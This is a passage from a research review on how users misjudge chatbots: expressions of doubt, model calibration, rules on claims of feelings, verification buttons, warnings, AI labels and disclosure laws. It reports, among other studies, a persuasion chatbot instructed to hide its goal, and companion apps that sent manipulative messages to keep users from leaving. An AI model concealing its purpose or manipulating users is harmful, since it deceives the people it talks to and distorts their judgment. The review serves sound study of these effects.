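One explanation is that first-person doubt also made people warier of the AI's other answers. When the AI was wrong but expressed no doubt, the first-person group got 44% of the questions right, compared with 33% in the impersonal group. The group that never saw any doubt also got 33% right on questions the AI answered wrongly. People may hear "I'm not sure" as a comment on the system and "it's not clear" as a comment on the question. Participants' own explanations support this reading, since about 21% of the first-person group put the doubt down to the system's limitations, compared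 with 7% of the impersonal group. Kim and colleagues had not planned to analyse right and wrong answers separately, so a new experiment is needed to confirm this.

Ratings of human-likeness hardly changed, so the benefit evidently did not depend on making the system seem more or less human. Kim and colleagues warn that first-person wording could also strengthen a misleading message, such as unjustified confidence. The people without AI still got the most questions right. Nearly all of them searched the internet, while most of the others did not search and had a system that was wrong half the time.

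### When expressing doubt helps

Kim and colleagues placed the expressions of doubt at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. The expressions helped because participants had been trusting a very unreliable system. The same random doubt could do harm if the system were usually right.

When the AI was right, first-person expressions of doubt reduced participants' accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%, a loss of 3.0 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, they raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, a gain of 8.4 points. If a developer added such doubt to every answer, and a share *p* of the answers were right, users would gain roughly 8.4(1 − *p*) points and lose 3.0*p*. The gain and loss are equal when *p* is about 74%. If the AI were right more often than that, doubt on every answer would cause more errors than it prevented.

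Expressing doubt can still help users of a more accurate system if it appears mainly on wrong answers. If *w* is the share of wrong answers that express doubt and *r* is the share of right answers that do, users benefit when 8.4(1 − *p*)*w* is greater than 3.0*pr*. For a system that is right 90% of the time, *w* has to be more than about 3.2 times *r*. At 95%, it has to be almost seven times *r*. This is why saying "I'm not sure" out of habit doesn't help users of such systems. The estimates behind this calculation are imprecise, though, and users might respond more strongly once they learned that the doubt was informative.

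Two other findings support expressing doubt truthfully. Kim and colleagues describe a study by Radensky and colleagues of a conversational music recommender, in which accurate signals of confidence raised trust the most without encouraging overreliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment in which matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy. A human-like phrase can therefore improve calibration if it accurately conveys how reliable the system is.

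Users also have to believe that an answer is more likely to be wrong when the system expresses doubt about it. A few of Kim and colleagues' participants thought the system expressed doubt to seem more human or to avoid blame. People who think so have little reason to check those answers first.

There seems to be no direct replication of the medical experiment, but a later experiment shows that how a system presents uncertainty also matters. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting its errors. They may have taken the unmarked words as certain. Marking the uncertainty of the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Marking the uncertainty of each relationship stated in the answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because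 they relied on the AI to show where it might be wrong.

### Whether models' confidence matches their accuracy

Developers can make a model express doubt truthfully only if its confidence is related to its accuracy. Training often weakens that relationship. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues note that people who rate answers during training tend to prefer confident ones, whether or not they are right, and that the automated scoring used in training also tends to favour certainty over accuracy.

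A model's stated confidence can match its accuracy on one task but not on another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put its confidence at about 98 out of 100 but was right only about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the easier version of the same test and slightly overconfident on the harder one. But *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy when it had to spot AI-generated portraits.

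In the first of these tests, models from six developers stated a confidence of 80 or above for 72% of their wrong answers. On the harder version, GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 26 wrong answers, and only two had a stated confidence below 80. Adding "I'm not sure" to every answer below 80 would have warned users about only those two.

Accuracy and calibration also don't necessarily improve together. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger models generally did better, but newer models didn't always do better. Two models were better calibrated than the human tester.

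A system's confidence can be useful even when it is too high overall, as long as it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chance of settling open problems in geometry, then had it try 87 of them. When a problem it solved was compared with one it didn't, the solved problem had the higher estimate about 71% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Developers could correct such estimates for overconfidence and use them to decide which answers need a warning.

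These tests mostly asked models for a number, while users normally see only words. They also predate GPT-6.2 Astra, but that model's high hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' test gives little reason to think the problem has gone away.

### Rules on claims of feelings and selfhood

Developers can also write rules for how a model describes itself. Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues quote a strict early set from Glaese and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind. The rules barred a chatbot from claiming feelings, preferences, opinions or religious beliefs, from pretending to have a body, a human identity or a life history, and from building a relationship with the user.

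*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) used other language models to count human-like behaviours in conversations with GPT-4o. Apart from the word "I", relationship-building was the most common type, followed by claims about inner states and then other signs of personhood. Claims of having a body were the rarest. A rule against pretending to have a body is easy to justify but would change few replies. The rule against building a relationship would change many more, but it conflicts with the friendly manner many companies want.

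Disclaimers alone don't solve the problem. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) found that models' disclaimers appeared in the same conversations as many human-like expressions, and that asking a model to play a role was especially effective at getting past the disclaimers. Someone who reads that a chatbot has no feelings and then receives several sympathetic messages from it has to decide which to believe.

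A rule against claiming feelings also differs from a rule that requires a model to deny them. A model can follow the first by answering without mentioning feelings, while the second commits its developer to the claim that the model has none. Freire and colleagues argue that researchers should judge such claims one capacity at a time, because a system that functions as though it has goals or a memory need not be conscious.

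A practical argument against letting companion chatbots claim emotional needs is that users may believe them. Freire and colleagues describe an analysis by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 Reddit posts about Replika and mental health. Some users felt obliged to look after the chatbot's apparent emotions and needs, occasionally ahead of their own. The posts can't show how common this is, but these users had misjudged what the chatbot needed from them, and messages that express needs could easily encourage that mistake.

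### What users could lose

Many participants in the rewriting study found human-like replies easier to deal with, more natural and more entertaining, but many also worried about deception or dependence. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) describes human-likeness as useful in virtual healthcare and in making legal help more accessible. It argues that people who ask a chatbot for advice have a real need that a colder reply might not meet.

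Human-like design can also keep people using a product, but that benefit is hard to separate from the risk of misplaced trust. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), participants trusted automation more after using a chatbot, which they often described as warm and attentive. They also found it effective, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved. The paper concludes that anthropomorphism increases engagement and trust but encourages misplaced trust.

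For older people, ease of use may matter more than a human personality. In research by Yu and Chen, described by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, older adults' willingness to accept healthcare chatbots depended on how well they expected the chatbot to work, how much effort they thought it would take and what other people thought. Asking questions in ordinary words reduces effort, and a system can allow that without a human name or claims of feeling. But some of the older people in Pradhan and colleagues' study wanted company from Alexa, and a plainer assistant might disappoint them.

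Isolated users have the most to lose, and possibly the most to gain, from changes to how a companion chatbot speaks. Freire and colleagues cite reports that companion chatbots offer support, a chance to express oneself and short-term relief from loneliness. They also describe Zhang and colleagues' study of 1,131 users of the chatbot-character service Character.AI. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use it mainly for companionship, and those who did so had lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. It is unclear whether the chatbot made them feel worse or people who already felt worse sought it out. Making it less warm might therefore help some users break a harmful habit but take comfort away from others.

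Developers can remove some humanlike features without removing them all. Freire and colleagues describe research by De Freitas and colleagues, who found that some companion apps sent manipulative messages to keep users talking when they tried to say goodbye. One app, Flourish, did not. A company could drop such messages and any claim that the chatbot needs the user, while keeping the polite, conversational replies that make it easy to use.

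## Reminders, checking tools and disclosure rules

A developer can also keep a chatbot's friendly manner but counter its influence with a warning, links to sources, a button for checking the answer or a notice that users are talking to an AI. Links to good sources help people tell right answers from wrong ones, at least a little. General warnings help less reliably, and a notice that a chatbot is an AI changes very little because nearly everyone already knows. People do react when they learn what operators have told a chatbot to do, but the main disclosure rules for chatbots are about telling users that the system is an AI.

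### A conversational manner and a button for checking

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar gave false health information to 477 people who thought they were helping to test a new AI assistant. Each participant sent the assistant one question from a prepared list, received a wrong answer and rated how credible it was. Some answers were badly wrong, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

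Participants found the false answers more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar explain this by what they call the negative machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgments and cannot detect emotions. People were less likely to apply this rule to a more conversational assistant, so they had one less reason to doubt its answers. This is some of the most direct evidence that people believe an AI's errors more readily when it seems less like a machine. It also fits Yazan and colleagues' finding that people accepted more wrong answers from a warm chatbot.

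The doubt that disappeared was not well founded, though, because whether a machine can detect emotions has no bearing on whether ginger treats cancer. A conversational manner would presumably weaken the same doubt when the assistant was right, which would help users. The evidence on manner is also mixed. Blanchard and colleagues list an experiment by Pak and colleagues in which a polite AI made users less susceptible to its invented answers.

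Liao and Sundar also varied how participants could check the answer. One group had no way to check it. A second saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A third could press a button to find out whether evidence supported the answer, and a fourth had to press the button before continuing.

In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Pennsylvania State University news article, McVerry (2026) reports that trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and that the icon alone was not enough to lower it. Nearly half of those who had the choice pressed the button.

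People who chose to press the button may have been more doubtful to begin with. Researchers can avoid that problem by comparing everyone who was required to press it with everyone who had no button. A harder problem is that every answer in the experiment was false, so the results cannot show whether the button would also lead people to reject correct answers. Outside the laboratory, a button might rely on the same kind of model that produced the false answer.

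### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. The participants treated contradictions as a bad sign and looked for sources to check ChatGPT's answers. The researchers, several of whom had also run the medical experiment on "I'm not sure", then ran an experiment with both right and wrong answers to test how such features affected reliance.

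The 308 participants, all American adults, did the same kind of task as in Chen, Kim and colleagues' later experiment. They answered eight two-option questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, with help from the fictional assistant Theta, which was right half the time. Each participant saw some answers with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

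The last column of the table is a calculation. It assumes that the rates at which people accept right answers and wrong answers would stay the same if the assistant were right 95% of the time.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy (Theta right 50% of the time) | Expected accuracy (Theta right 95% of the time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
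| Neither | 67% | 78% | 45% | 65% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 75% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 71% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% | 77% |

Participants accepted more wrong answers than right ones when the answers came with no explanation or sources, because the researchers had chosen questions where the wrong answer seemed more plausible.

Explanations made people more willing to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong, which reduced underreliance but increased overreliance. The human-like manner had much the same effect in the earlier worked example. With sources alone, people accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, which reduced both underreliance and overreliance.

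The best format still depends on how accurate the assistant is. If *p* is the share of its answers that are right, people should get 73.4*p* + 31.8(1 − *p*) percent of the questions right when they see only sources, and 79.9*p* + 23.1(1 − *p*) percent when they see both sources and explanations. Leaving out the explanation therefore helps only when *p* is below about 57%. People catch more errors without it, but at higher accuracy this gain is outweighed by the right answers they reject. Adding sources to an explanation improved results at every level of accuracy, although the gain on right answers was tiny.

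With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, all four formats do much worse than accepting every answer, although people would probably learn to accept more from such an assistant.

Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One put more than two thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but gave populations of around 213 million for Brazil and around 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. Kim and colleagues had not planted the contradictions, which occurred only in wrong answers, so something else about those three questions could have made a difference. In the later experiment, Chen, Kim and colleagues did plant contradictions, and these also reduced agreement. Developers could use software to look for contradictions and highlight them.

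Sources help less when people don't open them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source and 45 did so every time they had the chance. Yazan and colleagues found a similar split between habitual checkers and habitual non-checkers. When Theta was wrong, even people who clicked got only 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may also have been more careful in other ways.

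Some participants treated the presence of links as a sign of quality. One felt that answers with sources were "more credible", and 29 mentioned rejecting answers because they had no sources. Kim and colleagues used genuine, mostly accurate sources, but they warn that real products sometimes cite pages that don't support their answers or don't exist. A list of bad links could increase overreliance for the same reason an explanation does.

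People may prefer other sources to the links a chatbot provides. Yazan and colleagues had their chatbot give links with its answers, but those links accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened. Searching online can also mislead people. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which people who searched online to check false or misleading news articles became 18% to 22% more likely to rate them as true.

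### Warnings, highlighting and withheld answers

Designers have also tried to make people stop and think without giving them any new evidence. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three such methods with plain advice. Their 400 American participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, an admission test for US law schools, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and then answered again. They could earn a small bonus for accuracy.

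One method added a sentence reminding people to verify the information. Another coloured the words the model generated with the least certainty. The third, which the researchers call an implicit answer, gave advice that led up to a conclusion but left participants to work it out.

Bo and colleagues measured reliance only when the advice differed from a participant's first answer. Their appropriate reliance ratio is the share of good advice that participants followed divided by the share of bad advice that they followed. A ratio of 1 means that participants followed good and bad advice at the same rate.

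| LSAT questions | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Appropriate reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words coloured | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three methods lowered the share of bad advice that people followed, although the reminder's effect was only borderline statistically significant. Colouring words and withholding the answer also seem to have made people less likely to follow good advice, but those declines could be due to chance. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio.

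If the declines are real, colouring uncertain words made people reject an extra 18 of every 100 pieces of bad advice and an extra 14 of every 100 pieces of good advice, compared with plain advice. If accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice are equally serious mistakes, the method does more harm than good when more than about 56% of the advice people disagree with is good. That would usually be true with an accurate assistant, and in those cases the method replaces overreliance with underreliance.

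This trade-off was clearer with the jars. If any movement towards the advice counts as following it, people who had to work out the answer followed 57% of the bad advice, compared with 85% for people who got plain advice. But they also followed less of the good advice, 67% compared with 91%. Many evidently decided that the sums weren't worth the trouble. None of the methods significantly improved the ratio for the jars.

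The evidence that the reminder worked on the LSAT questions is therefore fairly weak. Bo and colleagues tested the ratio 12 times, once for each of the three methods on the LSAT questions and three times for each on the jars, where they used three definitions of following advice. One result at *p* = 0.04 could easily occur by chance among that many tests. The ratio can also mislead. Someone who followed 10% of good advice and 5% of bad advice would have a ratio of 2, better than any in the table, despite ignoring 90% of the good advice.

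No method significantly changed how many LSAT questions people finally got right. Participants were right 36% of the time on their own and 46% after seeing the model's advice. They would have reached 62% if they had given the right answer whenever either they or the model had it. On average, they also gained more confidence after relying wrongly on the advice than after relying on it appropriately, so asking how sure they felt would not have identified their mistakes.

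Other tests of general warnings are discouraging. Blanchard and colleagues conclude in their review that such warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods they examined. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. In a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues found that warning people about AI as a source of information lowered their trust in AI generally but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims an AI had made.

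A warning might work when people can check an answer on the spot. They can check an LSAT answer using only the question, but they can't count the hidden beans in a photograph or test a claim about ginger by looking at an icon. That would explain most of these results, but not the trial with medical students, who could presumably have compared ChatGPT's diagnosis with what they had learned. Familiarity may matter too, since people soon stop reading a sentence that appears under every answer. Bo and colleagues doubt that their reminder would stay effective over months of use.

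### Telling people that it is an AI

Warnings about errors address reliability, while a notice that the user is talking to an AI can correct only users who think they are talking to a person.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such a notice in late July 2026 with 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants gave their opinion on one of 60 policies, chatted with a chatbot that argued for it, and gave their opinion again. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. The researchers told all participants that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

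One group saw no notice. Another saw a card labelled "AI-generated" before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third group saw the same card with the chatbot's instructions added, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

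The label made no practical difference to persuasion, and it didn't change how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found the conversation. Of those who saw the label, 98% remembered it afterwards, so they had noticed it. But people didn't need it, because 98% to 99% of each group knew they had been talking to an AI, even without the label. Almost 30% of the group with no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

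Earlier research had similar results. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite experiments in which labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and in which conversations changed people's minds about equally whether they believed they were talking to an AI or a person. In the study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, labels also made no difference to how much flattery swayed people.

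Showing people the instructions cut the chatbot's influence by about half. They found the conversation more manipulative, silently argued back more and rated the chatbot about five points colder on a 100-point scale, but did not become noticeably angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than the group with no notice, so the effect did not come from people giving up early. In a real campaign, they could have ignored the chatbot altogether.

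This is good evidence that people respond to information about a system's purpose, but it is less clear which information mattered. Everyone already knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot, and the card revealed the chatbot's aim, method and secrecy all at once. Learning that a chatbot was instructed to hide its purpose would make most people wary, even if they would have accepted an openly persuasive one.

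Less persuasion does not necessarily mean better judgment either. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not compare people's opinions with the quality of the arguments. If the chatbot's facts were right, some participants may have dismissed good evidence because of its source, which would be a kind of underreliance. If its facts were wrong or one-sided, the extra caution helped them. The disclosure corrected a misjudgment of the chatbot's motives, but researchers would have to check the facts separately to know how it affected judgments of reliability.

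### Whether reminders could do harm

Regular reminders are supposed to help users who become dependent on a companion chatbot, on the theory that people will feel less close to it if they keep in mind that it cannot feel human emotion. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo disputed this in an opinion paper published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026.

*Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, a news release from Laestadius's university, UW-Milwaukee, sets out their argument. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know their companions are not human and become strongly attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them, tease them or tell everyone at school. Since confiding tends to make people feel closer, reminding them that the chatbot is not human could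 strengthen the attachment the reminder was meant to weaken.

Laestadius adds that reminders may encourage intimate disclosures, according to the Milwaukee public radio station WUWM (2026). Conversations with a chatbot lack the protection of conversations with a doctor or lawyer. If a user already assumes that a chatbot keeps secrets because it has nobody to gossip with, a reminder that it is only a machine does not alert them to the company that stores the conversation.

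The researchers also worry that reminders could distress people who feel isolated, who may find it painful to hear again that the one thing that makes them feel supported is not a person. In the most extreme cases, they warn, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They cite the last message of one young person who had wanted to join a chatbot in its world. A single message cannot show what effect a reminder would have had, but it is a reason to test reminders carefully before sending them to people in crisis.

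The two objections are compatible, because a reminder that tells people nothing new can still hurt them. It may leave a user's beliefs unchanged but turn their attention to the fact at a bad moment in the conversation. Someone can know that a friend is moving away and still not want to hear about it every three hours.

An opinion article in Undark (2025) argues for frequent reminders in emotionally sensitive conversations instead of a single notice at the start. It says chatbots should disclose that they are AI and have clear limits, stop going along with delusions, and direct people at risk to human support. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may do less harm in less emotional conversations, so they don't reject all of them. They want researchers to find out when chatbots should send reminders and when they should hold them back. Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo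 works, adds that researchers need to find the best wording.

Neither side has an experiment that settles the matter. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept a banner on the screen throughout the conversation and found that it did not change how warm the chatbot seemed, but their participants discussed public policy for a few minutes with a chatbot they had never used before. To test the objection, a company could randomly assign regular users of a companion app to different reminders or none, and measure their distress, their dependence and how much they disclose. It would need to arrange help in advance for anyone who became upset.

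### Which mistakes the rules address

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, it requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are interacting with an AI, but does not prescribe how the notice should look. Laws in New York and California, including California's SB 243, require some chatbots to give regular reminders that they are not human.

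These laws mainly address one way people can misjudge AI. Other rules come closer to addressing motives and reliability, but they were not written specifically for everyday chatbots.

| Rule | What it requires | Mistake it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Users must know that they are dealing with an AI | Taking an AI for a person |
| New York and California laws on reminders | Regular reminders that a chatbot is not human | Taking an AI for a person, and indirectly thinking that it has feelings |
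| EU Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising | Advertisements must carry a label and name their sponsor | Misjudging motives |
| US action against deceptive claims about AI | Companies must be able to support what they claim | Misjudging reliability |

Without a label, at most about 2% of the people in the British experiment failed to recognize the chatbot as an AI. Article 50 therefore corrects a rare mistake when people open a chatbot themselves or receive a long, polished reply on a screen. It could matter much more on the telephone or in a short text exchange, where an AI is harder to recognize. People can also reasonably want to know whether they are dealing with an AI, even if knowing does not change their opinions.

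The reminder laws are also meant to address emotional dependence, but users who grow attached to a companion usually know it isn't a person. They are more likely to think that it cares about them, or to forget that a company can change it or profit from it. Telling them "This is not a human" only indirectly contradicts the belief that it cares, and doesn't remind them of the company's role.

The European regulation on political advertising deals with motives. Advertisers must name the sponsor and, if they use personal data to choose an audience, explain the main reasons why someone is seeing the advertisement. The regulation does not cover chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest it as a model for telling people whose interests a chatbot serves. A shopping assistant could then have to disclose that its maker told it to favour certain brands. They add that such disclosures would have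 to be binding and open to audit, because a company could falsely claim good intentions, which would be worse than disclosing nothing.

For reliability, the existing rules mostly concern what companies claim and who is liable for mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues describe a US Federal Trade Commission campaign, begun in September 2024, against deceptive claims about AI. One company, DoNotPay, had to pay $193,000 for marketing its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence. This kind of enforcement targets the claims that cause overreliance, which matters because a warning under each answer can do little for users once advertising has led them to expect a lawyer.

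In a 2024 case, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information its chatbot had given a customer, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on the airline's website. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. The decision gives companies a reason to make their chatbots more accurate instead of relying on customers to check. It also rules out, in law, the mistake of treating the chatbot as someone other than the company that runs it.

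None of the rules in the table requires a company to tell users which kinds of question its assistant tends to get wrong. Some evidence suggests this would help. Blanchard and colleagues describe research by Cabrera and colleagues in which people who were told where an AI system tended to fail became better at spotting its errors and relying on it appropriately, in three kinds of task. Unlike a general warning, such a description gives people a reason to check some answers and accept others. A company would have to revise the description with every new model.
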